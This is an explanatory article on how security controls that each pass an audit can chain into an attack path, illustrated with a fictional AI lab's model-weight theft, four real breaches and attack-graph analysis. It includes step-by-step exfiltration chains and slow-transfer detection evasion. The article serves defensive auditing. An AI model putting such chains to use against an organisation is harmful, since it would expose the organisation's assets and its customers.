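# Attack chains through individually sound security controls, and what they mean for auditing the protection of AI model weights

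## How can controls that each pass inspection add up to an insecure system?

An attack chain is a sequence of steps in which each step gives an attacker what the next one needs. One step might give access to an employee's laptop, the next a key to the company's servers, and a later one the file the attacker wants. Organisations defend themselves with controls, which are safeguards with stated requirements. Examples include multifactor login (which demands a second proof of identity besides the password), the regular replacement of keys, and firewall rules about which connections may enter or leave a network. Auditors inspect the controls, often one at a time, and record whether each meets its requirement. A control that does is individually sound. An organisation's controls can all be individually sound and still leave an attack chain open to its most valuable asset.

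The path begins with a foothold, the first machine or account inside the organisation that the attacker controls. What the attacker can do from there depends on privileges, the actions a system allows a given person or program to take. A credential is whatever gives its holder those privileges, such as a password, a digital key, or a role (a named bundle of privileges that a program can take on). An over-broad credential permits more than its holder's task requires. Lateral movement means getting from the foothold to other machines and accounts inside the same organisation. To get stolen data out, the attacker also needs an egress path, which is any route by which data can leave a network.

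For a company that develops frontier AI, the asset may be the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. The US research organisation RAND (2024) defined five security levels for protecting weights, each based on the class of attacker it should stop. It focused on weights because they hold the product of everything expensive in training. It cites reports that training cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids that expense. The thief needs only computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal, and can then use the model without restrictions or monitoring.

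### An example laboratory

Fernhollow is a fictional AI company. It keeps its staff's laptops up to date with security fixes and requires a second factor for every login. One engineer, Ines, maintains the build service, a group of servers that turn source code into working software.

Fernhollow keeps the build service's key in a vault, a program that stores secrets and releases them only to approved readers, and replaces the key every 30 days. The security team has approved Ines as a reader because she needs the key to repair the service. Anyone who holds the key can run jobs on the build servers, and those jobs take on the build role, which can read every storage bucket (a named container for files in cloud storage). When the security team approved that role, the buckets held only code and the output of earlier builds. A year later, another team backed up a copy of the model weights to one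 of them. The original weights are in a separate, much more tightly guarded store.

Fernhollow's servers are allowed to send data outside the network only to one approved cloud provider, where the company rents storage. Anyone with a payment card, including an attacker, can rent storage there too.

An auditor comes, inspects three controls and passes all three.

| Control | Requirement | What the auditor finds | Verdict |
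|---|---|---|---|
| Staff laptops | Current patches; multifactor login for every user | Both in place on every laptop | Pass |
| Build-service key | Storage in the vault; replacement every 30 days; a named approver for each reader and for the role | Complete records for all of it | Pass |
| Outbound traffic | Servers send data only to the approved provider | The firewall blocks every other destination | Pass |

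Then an attacker sends Ines a phishing message, posing as a supplier, and persuades her to open an attachment that starts a program on her laptop. The program doesn't need to exploit a missing patch, because Ines launched it herself, or get past a second factor, because she had already logged in. The attacker now has a foothold on the laptop and uses it to request the build key under Ines's name. The vault releases the key because she is an approved reader. The attacker then uses the key to get into the build servers, which is the lateral movement. A job on those servers takes on the build role, reads the bucket with the replica, and sends a copy to an account the attacker opened the week before. The firewall allows the transfer because the account is with the approved cloud provider.

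Every control in the table would still pass inspection the next morning. Replacing the key every month does not help, because whoever controls Ines's laptop can fetch the new one.

The steps are all familiar. RAND's list of 38 "attack vectors" against model weights includes social engineering (such as phishing), the expansion of illegitimate access, and additional, less secure copies of sensitive data. RAND had experts score how feasible each vector is for attackers of different means, but cautioned that scoring vectors separately doesn't account for an attacker's ability to chain them together. It also expected the size of frontier weights, which run to terabytes, to make theft easier to notice or prevent. That helps a defender who monitors the volume of outbound data, but Fernhollow's rule limits only its destination.

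### Local requirements and a property of the whole

An auditor can check each requirement in the table by examining one part of the system: the laptops, the key and its records, or the firewall. But whether a route leads from outside to the weights depends on how all the parts are arranged, so the auditor can't determine it by examining any one of them alone.

A little notation makes the difference exact. Write u → v for "whoever has u can get v". Fernhollow then contains this path:

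outsider → Ines's laptop → build key → build servers → replica of the weights → copy outside

Each arrow connects two neighbours, and Fernhollow approved most of the arrows for good reasons. But whether the system is secure depends on the transitive closure of the arrows, which is the set of all pairs connected by some sequence of arrows. That set includes the pair (outsider, copy outside), which nobody approved because nobody was ever required to.

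Gong and Qian's *The Complexity and Composability of Secure Interoperation* analyses this problem for access lists, which record who may read whose files. In its example, Alice supervises Bob at a research organisation and may read his files, but he may not read hers. A corporation then buys the organisation. Charles is the corporation's vice president for research, and his secretary, Diana, may read his files. After the merger, it seems natural to let Charles read Alice's project papers. But if Bob is also allowed to read Diana's files, he can reach Alice's files through Diana and Charles, which the research organisation's own list forbids. Both lists were secure before the merger, and each new permission looks harmless alone.

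Gong and Qian derive two requirements from this for any combination of systems. Whatever access one system permitted on its own must remain permitted, and whatever it denied must remain denied, whether the access is direct or indirect. To check a combination, an auditor can compute the closure of the joined lists and compare it with the closure of each original list. The work grows at most with the cube of the number of entries. Attack graphs, the maps that security teams draw of the steps open to an attacker, rest on similar reasoning. Repairing a combination that fails the check is harder, because finding the largest set of new permissions that can safely stay is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every large case in reasonable time. For a place like Fernhollow, the check itself takes little computation, provided that somebody has written down all the arrows.

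Researchers had met a subtler form of the problem in the 1980s, while working on systems that hold both secret and unclassified data. One property they wanted was noninterference, which means that nothing users without clearance can see depends on what cleared users do. Daryl McCullough showed that components with a property of this kind can form a system that lacks it. He raised the problem in *Specifications for Multi-Level Security and a Hook-Up Property* (McCullough, 1987) and developed it in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (McCullough, 1988). In *A general theory of composition for a class of "possibilistic" properties*, McLean (1996) wrote that the security community had struggled with the problem ever since.

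In a toy example, two machines that would each pass inspection alone leak information when connected. Each machine receives secret messages and sends out a random number of its own. At closing time, it publicly announces whether the total number of secret messages it received and sent was odd or even. The random messages make both results equally likely, so an outsider who hears one machine's announcement learns nothing about what came in. Suppose the machines are then connected so that each one's random messages go to the other. Both machines count every message that passes between them, but only the first also receives secret messages from elsewhere. If the two announcements differ, anyone who hears both knows that an odd number of secret messages came in from elsewhere.

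The leak in this case needs traffic in both directions. If the second machine's random messages go somewhere else, they scramble its announcement again. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved the general result, which McCullough had conjectured, that noninterference is preserved when systems are composed without feedback. They also gave a method for composing systems with it. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld later found, in *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems*, that a weaker form of noninterference, enforced by practical code-checking tools such as Jif and SPARK Examiner, also fails to carry over when two systems run side by side.

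The theorems concern information flow in formal models, whereas Fernhollow's problem is a chain of ordinary permissions, so Gong and Qian's merger is the closer match. Some security properties do survive when systems are combined. *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) describes one called restrictiveness, which holds for the whole system if each of the connected systems has it. Local requirements can therefore add up to a global guarantee if someone chooses them for that purpose, which nobody at Fernhollow did.

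Engineers call a property "emergent" when it results from how the parts of a system combine. *Engineering Trustworthy Secure Systems* (Ross, Winstead and McEvilley, 2022), a handbook published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as Special Publication 800-160, describes security this way. It warns that we can't assume a system is trustworthy because its parts are. Despite the familiar saying about the weakest link, we also can't assume the system is as trustworthy as its least trustworthy part. Someone who graded Fernhollow's three controls and gave the company the lowest of the three grades would still pass it.

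Ross and colleagues also separate verification, which confirms that a system meets its specified requirements, from validation, which confirms that it does what its owners need. Fernhollow's auditor performed verification. Ross and colleagues hold that meeting requirements does not by itself make a system secure, and that no observation can show an arbitrary system to be secure, though a single observation can show that one is insecure. They also note that an attacker may want an outcome that the system authorises for somebody else. This closely fits Fernhollow, where the company permits its own people or programs to read the key, run the job and send data to the provider.

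The handbook reprints one explanation for why organisations end up with requirements that stop at the edge of each part. John Thomas, president of the International Council on Systems Engineering in 2013, complained that systems engineers hand security to specialists as a set of allocated requirements, and that the specialists then concentrate on building secure parts rather than the secure system that was needed.

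### Chains of sound controls and controls that fail

Many thefts can be explained by the failure of a single control. Suppose Ines's laptop had missed a year of patches and the attacker had exploited one of the unpatched flaws, or Fernhollow had written its rule about outbound traffic but never switched it on. The theft would still take several steps, but an auditor could find the fault by examining that one control, and Fernhollow could fix it by meeting its existing requirement.

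If every control along an attack path already meets its standard, closing the path requires changing a requirement, and someone has to look at several controls together to know which one. A broken control only needs to be brought up to standard. It helps to keep these two situations apart when reading about real breaches, where one path can run through both a sound control and a broken one.

A sceptical auditor may object that Fernhollow was never sound. Least privilege is a standard principle of security design, which Ross and colleagues state as giving each element only the privileges its functions need. The build service doesn't need the weights, so on this view the build role fails, the table is wrong, and the supposed chain is just one bad control.

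A reviewer with a list of what every bucket contains would have cut the role down, and that alone would have stopped this theft. But the reviewer would have needed information from outside the role to tell that it was too broad. When the security team approved the role, the service needed everything in the buckets, so the role was no broader than its job. It became too broad when another team stored a replica there, although nobody changed the role. The risk also depended on who could use the role. If the vault had released the key only to the build servers, and never to a person's laptop, the role would still have had excess privilege, but this attacker could not have used it. Ines was on the list of readers, which connected the role to a machine that receives mail from strangers.

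Trimming permissions also has limits. If Fernhollow's build service packaged the weights for release, it would need to read them. Its role would then pass even the strictest least-privilege check, because it would grant only the access the service needs, but the path from Ines's laptop to the weights would still be open.

"Sound" has to mean that a control meets its requirement as written. If use by a thief were enough to fail a control, no auditor could issue a verdict until after the theft. With hindsight, one could perhaps fail the other controls too, because the laptops should have refused the attachment and the firewall rule should have named Fernhollow's own account at the provider, not the provider as a whole. The verdict therefore depends heavily on how the requirement is worded. Fernhollow's requirement for the key demanded a named approver. If it had read "no role that a staff laptop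 can reach may read the weights", the auditor would have failed the key, but only after tracing which laptops reach which roles and which buckets hold the weights.

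## How did real breaches pass through controls that had been checked?

Every control in the Fernhollow story could pass because the story is invented. In real breaches, the controls have been more mixed in quality. In four well-documented cases, attackers stole payment card data from the retailer Target (2013), customer records from the bank Capital One (2019), backups from the password-manager company LastPass (2022) and email from Microsoft's customers (2023). An outside assessor had certified Target's payment network shortly before the theft, and Capital One's internal auditors had examined its cloud systems. Less is public about earlier inspections at LastPass and Microsoft, but both companies relied on safeguards that seemed to cover the danger.

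### Target: a certificate for part of the network

The Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) is a reconstruction by congressional staff, who worked from press reports and expert analyses before Target had completed its own forensic examination. In the arrow notation used for Fernhollow, the path they pieced together has a gap in the middle:

outsider → contractor's login → billing portal → ? → tills → internal server → server abroad

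The contractor, Fazio Mechanical Services, was a small Pennsylvania refrigeration firm that logged in to Target's systems to send bills, submit contracts and manage projects. At least two months before the theft, attackers sent the firm infected emails and stole its login details. The firm reportedly relied on a free consumer anti-malware product that gave no real-time protection.

A second authentication factor might have made the stolen login useless. The card industry's security standard, which merchants must meet to process card payments, required one for remote access to payment networks. But the billing system was separate from the tills, and a former Target manager said the company rarely asked low-level contractors for a second factor. This could look reasonable to someone responsible only for the portal, because a thief with a refrigeration firm's login could apparently do little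 harm beyond tampering with the firm's invoices.

The committee's staff could not establish how the attackers got from the portal to the tills. A former member of Target's security team thought the company probably hadn't fully isolated the portal from the rest of its network. Outside researchers suggested that the attackers had used a default account in some management software. Whatever the route, the weak login was tolerable only as long as attackers couldn't reach important systems from the portal.

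The attackers installed a program on the tills that copied card details from memory, where a till briefly holds them unencrypted. They tried it on a few tills from 15 November and had it on most by 30 November. That day they also installed a second program on an internal server to send the data out. Target's detection system reportedly raised an urgent alert at each installation, and its antivirus software had flagged the same server around 28 November. The security team didn't react and had not allowed the detection system to delete such programs automatically.

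The attackers began sending data out on 2 December and continued for about two weeks. They sent it between 10 a.m. and 6 p.m., presumably to hide it in busy shopping-hour traffic. The staff noted that Target could have limited uploads to a list of approved servers. Target learned of the breach from the US Department of Justice on 12 December. Weiss and Miller (2014), in *The Target Data Breach*, put the losses at about 40 million card numbers and the personal information of up to 70 million customers.

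Target had passed its assessment against the card industry's standard in September, and the attackers first entered its network on 12 November. In its annual report, Target wrote that the assessor had found "the portion of our network that handles payment card information" compliant. The contractor and the portal could both lie outside that portion and still lead into it. But the Senate Commerce Committee's staff pointed to two of the standard's requirements, on removing unneeded default accounts and on monitoring critical files, that might have hindered the attackers. The staff's evidence doesn't settle whether the assessor judged one part of the network correctly without seeing what led into it, or passed a part that did not meet the standard.

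### Capital One: a broken firewall and a generous role

US authorities set out the Capital One theft in a criminal complaint in 2019. A misconfigured firewall let the intruder reach a server, the server's role had wide access to the bank's cloud storage, and the intruder used that role to download data on a large scale:

outsider → server behind the firewall → storage role → copy of the data

The Capital One breach exposed the personal information of 106 million credit card holders, according to *Capital One is fined $80 million for huge data breach* (Associated Press, 2020).

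Unlike the weak login at Target, the firewall's fault was a plain malfunction, and someone inspecting the firewall alone could have found it. But the same fault would have exposed far less if the role had been able to read only what the server needed. As at Fernhollow, the danger of the role also depended on who could reach it, and a working firewall would have kept this intruder from reaching it.

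The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a US bank regulator, fined the bank $80 million for failing to assess risks effectively before it moved significant operations to the public cloud, and for failing to correct the deficiencies promptly (OCC, 2020). According to the law firm Fox Rothschild (2020), the findings covered the "design and implementation" of certain network security controls. These are different faults, because a control can be implemented exactly as specified and still be badly designed.

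The bank's internal auditors had checked its cloud systems but failed to identify numerous weaknesses and gaps, according to the regulator's finding reported in American Banker's *Capital One released from consent order related to 2019 data breach*. The auditors did raise some concerns, but the board failed to take effective action on certain of them. The bank had begun moving to the cloud in 2015, so it had about four years to find and fix the faults. Better auditing might have caught the weaknesses the auditors missed, but it would not have fixed the board's failure to act on concerns they had already raised.

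### Microsoft: a consumer key that opened company mail

After someone logs in to an online service, the service typically issues an authentication token, a cryptographically signed digital pass that it then accepts in place of the password. Anyone who holds the signing key can forge tokens. In May and June 2023, a group known as Storm-0558 forged tokens for Microsoft's email service using a key that Microsoft had created in 2016. US investigators assess the group to be affiliated with China.

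The official inquiry is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that examined major intrusions. In a passage reproduced in Help Net Security's *A “cascade” of errors let Chinese hackers into US government inboxes* (2024), the board explains that the stolen key was meant for consumer accounts, but a flaw in the system for validating tokens let it work on company accounts too. Together, the key and the flaw opened "essentially any Exchange Online account".

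? → consumer signing key → forged token → company mailbox

How Storm-0558 got the key remains unknown. The operation may have begun as early as 2021, when the group compromised a device, according to Duo's account of the board's findings. That would not explain how the key left Microsoft. The board noted that Microsoft did not know when the group discovered it could use consumer keys to forge tokens for company mail.

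Even so, two safeguards in the known part of the path might have contained the theft. The first was keeping consumer keys separate from company mail. If the validation system had enforced that separation, a thief with the consumer key could not have forged a working pass to a government mailbox. The second was retiring old keys. A stolen key is useful only while some server still accepts it, and Microsoft's servers accepted this one about seven years after its creation. Regular replacement did not help at Fernhollow, but it does work against someone who has copied a single key and cannot get back in to copy the next one.

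Microsoft's customers had little chance to defend themselves. According to the board's summary in jmason.ie's *CISA report on the Storm-0558 2023 intrusion into Microsoft Exchange Online* (2024), the group entered the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals, including the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. A forged token makes it appear that a user has already logged in, so an organisation could enforce multifactor login for every employee and still have its mail stolen. This was a common-cause failure, in which one weakness defeated safeguards at many organisations at once.

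### LastPass: three secrets in separate places

LastPass customers keep their passwords in encrypted vaults, each opened with a master password that only the customer knows. LastPass backed up its customer database, including the vaults, to rented cloud storage and encrypted the backups a second time with its own key.

To read those backups, a thief needed three secrets. Two were an access key to get into the storage and a storage key to make the contents readable. LastPass kept the storage key encrypted in its source code, so the thief also needed the decryption key, which was in the work vaults of only four senior engineers. The account below follows the *Penalty Notice* (2025) from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, which fined LastPass £1,228,283. The ICO drew heavily on letters and submissions from LastPass. All dates in the account are from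 2022.

| Step | Safeguard | Why it seemed adequate | What the attacker carried forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take over a developer's laptop, detected on 11 August | Company-issued machine; multifactor login | The developer completed every login properly | Entry to the development systems |
| Copy 14 of about 200 source code collections | No customer data there; storage key encrypted | The decryption key was somewhere else | The encrypted storage key |
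| Take over a senior engineer's home computer on 12 August | Company network closed to personal computers | Remote staff needed a company laptop and a second factor to enter the network | The engineer's master password |
| Open the engineer's work vault | Second factor; only four people held the decryption key | A password alone was not enough | The decryption key and an access key |
| Copy the backups, 19 August to 22 September | Encryption; new access keys issued 16–18 August | LastPass believed the storage key was still safe | Customer data |

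LastPass never found out how the attacker took over the developer's laptop, partly because the attacker had tampered with the evidence and partly because a scheduled system upgrade happened at the same time. It is clearer how the attacker got into the engineer's home computer, which ran media-streaming software with a known, serious flaw. The attacker used that flaw to install a program that recorded keystrokes. The engineer's personal and work vaults shared one master password. The attacker then got past the second factor with a stolen cookie, a small file that marked the computer as a trusted device.

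After the first theft, LastPass listed the secrets the attacker might have seen and prioritized replacing those that had been readable. It also replaced the access keys, although these had not been in the source code. It did not immediately replace the storage key, because the attacker had only an encrypted copy. This was sensible if only the development systems were considered. But the attacker was already on the engineer's home computer on 12 August, the day LastPass opened its formal investigation into the laptop. On 20 August, two days after the company finished replacing the access keys, the attacker exported the contents of the engineer's vault. If LastPass had also quickly replaced the storage key and re-encrypted the backups with the new one, the copy from the source code would have been useless.

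Limiting the decryption key to four people gave less protection than it might seem to, because the attacker needed to compromise only one of them. As an illustration, if each engineer's computer independently had a 5 percent chance of compromise in a given year, the chance that at least one would be compromised was 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 percent. In practice, an attacker who learns who holds the key can concentrate on those people. LastPass said in a statement quoted by Computer Weekly that the attacker targeted one of the four engineers because of the controls protecting the company's own data centres.

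The ICO faulted LastPass for letting senior staff open their work vaults from personal devices and link their personal and work accounts under one master password. The company's rules allowed both practices at the time, and LastPass had promoted linked accounts to its business customers since May 2019.

The regulator judged that confining work vaults to company machines would have greatly reduced the risk without removing it, since the developer's laptop in the first theft was a company machine. It also judged that unlinking the accounts would have forced the attacker to wait, undetected, until the engineer typed the work password. LastPass held a certificate under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, at some time between the end of 2021 and the end of 2024. The penalty notice does not establish that it held one in August 2022, so its certificate is weaker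 evidence than Target's that an audit missed the attack path.

The attacker used valid credentials and imitated the engineer's usual activity, and the storage service did not send an alert until 15 October, more than three weeks after the copying had ended. The alert went to a mailing list made up almost entirely of staff from a sister business, and LastPass's security team did not learn of it until 2 November. The faulty list delayed the discovery of a theft that was already complete.

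### The resemblance to model weights

Of the four cases, the LastPass breach most resembles a theft of model weights. Target's attackers had to collect card details from tills as customers paid, and Storm-0558 had to enter mailboxes with forged tokens. The LastPass attacker only needed to copy a file that the company had already encrypted and stored, and someone stealing an AI company's weights would be in a similar position. Both kinds of company also have to give a few trusted engineers the access needed to keep the storage working, and attackers can get in through those engineers.

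Once a file is encrypted, its security depends on protecting the keys. LastPass followed good practice by spreading the three secrets across separate places, but one engineer's vault held two of them, and an earlier theft had exposed the third. The target was a backup, as it was at Fernhollow.

The LastPass thief got customers' names, email addresses and other details in readable form, but the passwords in their vaults stayed encrypted because LastPass had never had the master passwords. The ICO found no evidence that anyone had read the vault passwords. An AI company that runs its own model has a harder task in this respect. It must be able to decrypt the weights, so a thief could find everything needed to decrypt them somewhere inside the company.

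The size of the weights gives some protection, as RAND argued, but the LastPass breach suggests a limit to it, because the attacker copied data over 34 days. In that time, a thief could move two terabytes at an average of only about 5.5 megabits per second, roughly what one high-definition video stream uses. A defender who looks only for sudden bursts of traffic could miss the transfer.

### Sound, weak and broken links

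The table below sorts the links in these chains by whether the safeguard was sound, weak or broken. "Sound" means the same as it did for Fernhollow. A weak safeguard had either no requirement or one that left the gap open, and a broken safeguard did not work as intended.

| Breach | Sound | Weak | Plainly broken | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | The payment network, if the assessor was right | Contractor logins without a second factor; uploads to unapproved servers | Response to alerts | Route from portal to tills |
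| Capital One | None that the public findings identify | Role with wide storage access | Firewall configuration | Little about the path itself |
| Microsoft | Possibly the customers' own login checks | A 2016 key still valid in 2023 | Token validation | How the group got the key |
| LastPass | Developer's multifactor login; encryption of the storage key; replacement of access keys | Work vaults open to home computers; linked accounts; cookies that bypassed the second factor | None of the company's own before the copying ended | How the developer's laptop fell |

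Some of these placements are debatable. Target's network separation would belong under "broken" if the company had specified full isolation and failed to achieve it, and under "weak" if nobody had asked for full isolation. The engineer's media software was broken in the ordinary sense, but it was a private program on a private computer, and no LastPass control covered it. The engineer's home was in effect part of the company's defences, however, and counting it that way would move the software to the "broken" column.

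None of the four chains consists only of sound controls, which limits what we can conclude from them about auditing. At Target, Capital One and Microsoft, repairing a single broken safeguard could have stopped or greatly reduced the theft. For instance, an engineer testing Microsoft's validation system alone could have found the flaw by presenting a consumer key to company mail. A sceptic could fairly say that those three organisations needed better ordinary inspections before worrying about combinations of controls.

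LastPass is a better example of a chain that such inspections would miss. An auditor checking each safeguard against the company's own rules could have passed every one that the attacker met before the copying ended. Under stricter rules, the auditor could have failed the use of home computers without tracing any attack path. Tracing the path would have shown why home computer use mattered so much for these four engineers in particular, since one of their vaults, combined with stolen source code, was enough to open the backups.

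### Why chains look obvious afterwards

An investigator who knows how a breach ended can trace it back to its start and ignore every possibility that led nowhere. The defenders had to consider all of those possibilities without knowing which would matter. Hindsight therefore limits how much anyone should infer from the missed chances in a breach report.

Target's security system raised an urgent alert two days before data began to leave. The alert looks impossible to miss now that we know that date, but it carried only a generic name, and the Senate Commerce Committee's staff allowed that the security team might have taken it for a false alarm if the system raised them often. Suppose the system raised 100 similar alerts a day and one a month was real. Any given alert would then have about one chance in 3,000 of being real. The staff did not report the actual number of alerts, so nobody can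 say how negligent the team was, though ignoring several within days would be very hard to excuse if such alerts were rare.

The staff's method also tends to produce lists of missed chances. They used the "kill chain", a framework from researchers at the defence company Lockheed Martin, which divides an intrusion into seven phases. The attacker has to complete all seven, so the defender can stop the intrusion by blocking any one of them. After a successful theft, the defender has blocked none, and an analyst can suggest something that might have helped at each phase. Some of the staff's suggestions, such as acting on the alerts, were strong, but others, such as publishing less information about vendors, might have made little difference.

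Hindsight also affects judgements of the attackers' skill. A director at the security company McAfee called the program on Target's tills "absolutely unsophisticated", while a senior official at the Department of Homeland Security called it "incredibly sophisticated". Whether the defenders look careless or unlucky depends on which description the reader accepts.

One remedy is to judge a safeguard only by what people knew before the breach. *Cyber Safety Review Board* (Joyce, 2024), written by a member of the board, reports that the board found the Microsoft intrusion preventable and traced it to decisions that gave company security too low a priority. The ICO tied its criticism of LastPass more closely to earlier advice. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre had advised in 2019 that work passwords should not be accessible from a home vault, and in October 2021 it warned that a compromised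 personal device could give an attacker fairly easy access to company data. Both pieces of advice predate August 2022, so the regulator could call the practices inappropriate without using the theft as evidence.

There is still a selection problem, since the regulator examined these two practices because an attacker had used them. Other companies had also adopted linked accounts, since LastPass was promoting the feature, and some of their engineers presumably held equally valuable keys. To judge how dangerous the practice was, someone would need to know how many of those companies were never breached, which breach reports do not show.

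## How does an attack graph find a path that no single check sees?

A defender can look for attack paths before anyone uses them by building an attack graph, which links an attacker's possible steps by what each step requires and what it gives the attacker. *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs*, by Jha, Sheyner and Wing, reported that red teams, who test a system by attacking it as a real adversary would, were drawing enormous attack graphs by hand. This was tedious and error-prone, so researchers looked for ways to automate it.

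An attack graph has four ingredients:

- **Conditions** are statements that are either true or false, such as "the vault releases the build key to Ines" or "the attacker controls Ines's laptop".
- **Steps** are the attacker's possible actions. Each has preconditions, which must all be true before the attacker can take it, and effects, which are true afterwards.
- **The start set** contains the conditions that are true before the attack.
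- **The goal** is a condition the defender wants to keep false.

Let S₀ be the set of conditions that are true at the start. The attacker can take step i if everything the step needs is already true, or pre(i) ⊆ Sᵢ₋₁. The step then adds its effects to the set, so Sᵢ = Sᵢ₋₁ ∪ eff(i). An attack is a sequence of such steps that ends with the goal in the set.

To get Fernhollow's build key, the attacker needs Ines's laptop and also needs Ines to be on the vault's list of readers, but the arrow used earlier showed only the laptop. A step is an AND, because it needs all its preconditions. A condition that the attacker can bring about is an OR, because any one of the steps that produce it is enough. Safety engineers had long used similar diagrams, called fault trees, to work out how machines fail. The first such diagram for attacks was a "threat logic tree" that Weiss published in 1991, according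 to *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer, 2013).

### Fernhollow by hand

Nine facts about Fernhollow are enough to derive the theft. The last column shows where somebody would have to look for each one.

| No. | Fact | Meaning | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | getsMail(ines) | Outsiders can email Ines | Mail system |
| 2 | worksOn(ines, laptop) | Ines works on this laptop | Equipment inventory |
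| 3 | canFetch(ines, buildKey) | The vault gives Ines the build key | Vault's reader list |
| 4 | opens(buildKey, buildServers) | The key's holder can run jobs on the build servers | Build service settings |
| 5 | runsAs(buildServers, buildRole) | Those jobs take on the build role | Cloud settings |
| 6 | canRead(buildRole, backupBucket) | The role can read the backup bucket | Cloud permissions |
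| 7 | storedIn(weights, backupBucket) | The bucket holds a copy of the weights | Another team's backup records |
| 8 | canSendTo(buildServers, provider) | The firewall lets the servers send data to the provider | Firewall rules |
| 9 | rents(attacker, provider) | The attacker has storage at the same provider | Nowhere; the analyst assumes it |

The analyst also needs rules about what attackers can do. Capitalized words in the rules are blanks that any suitable name can fill, so the same rules would work at another company.

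- **Phishing:** controls(attacker, Machine) if getsMail(Person) and worksOn(Person, Machine).
- **Borrowed approval:** holds(attacker, Key) if controls(attacker, Machine) and worksOn(Person, Machine) and canFetch(Person, Key).
- **Key use:** controls(attacker, Server) if holds(attacker, Key) and opens(Key, Server).
- **Copying out:** holds(attacker, Data) if controls(attacker, Server) and runsAs(Server, Role) and canRead(Role, Bucket) and storedIn(Data, Bucket) and canSendTo(Server, Place) and rents(attacker, Place).

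The phishing rule pessimistically assumes that anyone who gets mail from strangers will eventually open a malicious attachment. This assumption is appropriate because the analysis is meant to find out what could happen.

The derivation starts from the nine facts and applies any rule whose conditions are all true, until no rule yields anything new.

| Line | What the attacker gains | Rule | Lines it depends on |
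|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | controls(attacker, laptop) | Phishing | 1, 2 |
| 11 | holds(attacker, buildKey) | Borrowed approval | 2, 3, 10 |
| 12 | controls(attacker, buildServers) | Key use | 4, 11 |
| 13 | holds(attacker, weights) | Copying out | 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 12 |

This table is also the attack graph. Each row is a step, and each number in the last column is an arrow leading into that step.

The rules find the path by joining facts that share a name. Line 11 exists because Ines appears in both the equipment inventory and the vault's reader list. Line 13 exists because the bucket that the build role can read also holds the backup. An auditor checking one control at a time would see only one of the two facts in each match.

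The patches, second factors and key replacement that Fernhollow's auditor checked appear in none of the four rules, because they close other paths. A fuller set would include a rule for unpatched software, for example, but Fernhollow's patching would stop it from applying. The auditor also confirmed that Ines was an approved reader and that the servers could send data to the provider. These facts counted towards a pass, but the attacker needs them both.

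### Deleting one fact at a time

The analyst can now delete each fact in turn and repeat the derivation.

| Deleted fact | A change that would delete it | What the attacker still gains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Block outside mail to Ines | Nothing |
| 2 | Take away Ines's laptop | Nothing |
| 3 | Release the key only to the build servers | The laptop |
| 4 | Require a second person to approve every job | The laptop and the key |
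| 5 | Run the jobs under a role with no access to storage | The laptop, the key and the build servers |
| 6 | Limit the role to the buckets that builds use | The same |
| 7 | Delete the backup or move it to the guarded store | The same |
| 8 | Allow uploads only to Fernhollow's own account at the provider | The same |
| 9 | None, since anyone can rent storage | The same |

Deleting any one of the nine facts breaks the path, because the graph contains only one path and it uses all of them. But some changes are much better than others. Fernhollow can't make change 9, and change 2 would stop Ines from working. Changes 5 to 8 protect the weights but leave the attacker in control of the build servers, where they could tamper with the company's software.

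Suppose that a colleague, Tomas, also maintains the build service. He gets outside mail, works on his own laptop and can fetch the key. The condition "attacker holds the build key" now has two possible causes, and either is enough. Deleting fact 1, 2 or 3 no longer protects the weights, because the attacker can phish Tomas instead. Deleting any one of facts 4 to 9 still protects them, because both routes pass through the build servers. LastPass was in a similar position with its four senior engineers. In larger graphs, a defender often has to delete several facts together to block every route.

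### The first programs

The earliest program of this kind, Kuang, looked for chains of permissions much like Fernhollow's. Baldwin (1987) described his approach in *Rule Based Analysis of Computer Security*. The program examined computers running Unix, an operating system in which each user decides who may read or change their files. Baldwin explained in *Kuang* that a computer's security depends partly on its protection mechanisms and partly on whether its users apply them consistently. Researchers had worked on the mechanisms but had done very little about inconsistent use.

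A longer report, also titled *Rule Based Analysis of Computer Security* (Baldwin, 1988), gives an example. A privileged user accidentally lets everyone change the file of instructions that runs when he logs in. An ordinary user can then add an instruction to that file and gain the privileged user's powers. Kuang searched backwards from the goal. An attacker can gain those powers by controlling what the privileged user runs, and can control what he runs by changing the login file, which anyone can change.

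In 1998, Phillips and Swiler extended the idea to computer networks and software flaws. Their program filled in attack templates, similar to the general rules above, with the details of a particular network. But they drew a different kind of graph, in which each node described the state of the entire network and each edge was an action that changed that state.

Sheyner and co-authors took up the same kind of graph in 2002, in a paper that Longstaff and Wing (2004) reprinted in *Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project*. They used a model checker, a program that explores the states a system can reach and tests whether a property always holds. Here the property was that the intruder never reaches the goal. An ordinary model checker stops at the first counterexample, but they modified theirs to return all of them, which together made up the attack graph. They defined the graph as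 a tuple (S, τ, S₀, Sₛ), where S is a set of states, τ the possible transitions between them, S₀ the initial states, and Sₛ the states in which the intruder has succeeded. They proved that the graph contained every attack possible in the model, and only states and transitions that were part of an attack.

Their example had two computers behind a firewall, one of which ran a database. An alarm system monitored traffic from outside but not traffic between the two computers. The intruder wanted full control of the database computer without setting off the alarm. A graph of whole states handles this goal easily because each state can record whether the alarm has gone off.

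### Why states multiply

A network described by n yes/no conditions has up to 2ⁿ possible states. Suppose an attacker can take over any of 20 laptops, in any order. The attacker might then control any of 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, sets of laptops. A graph of states may need a node for each set, while a graph of conditions needs only 20 nodes, one for each laptop.

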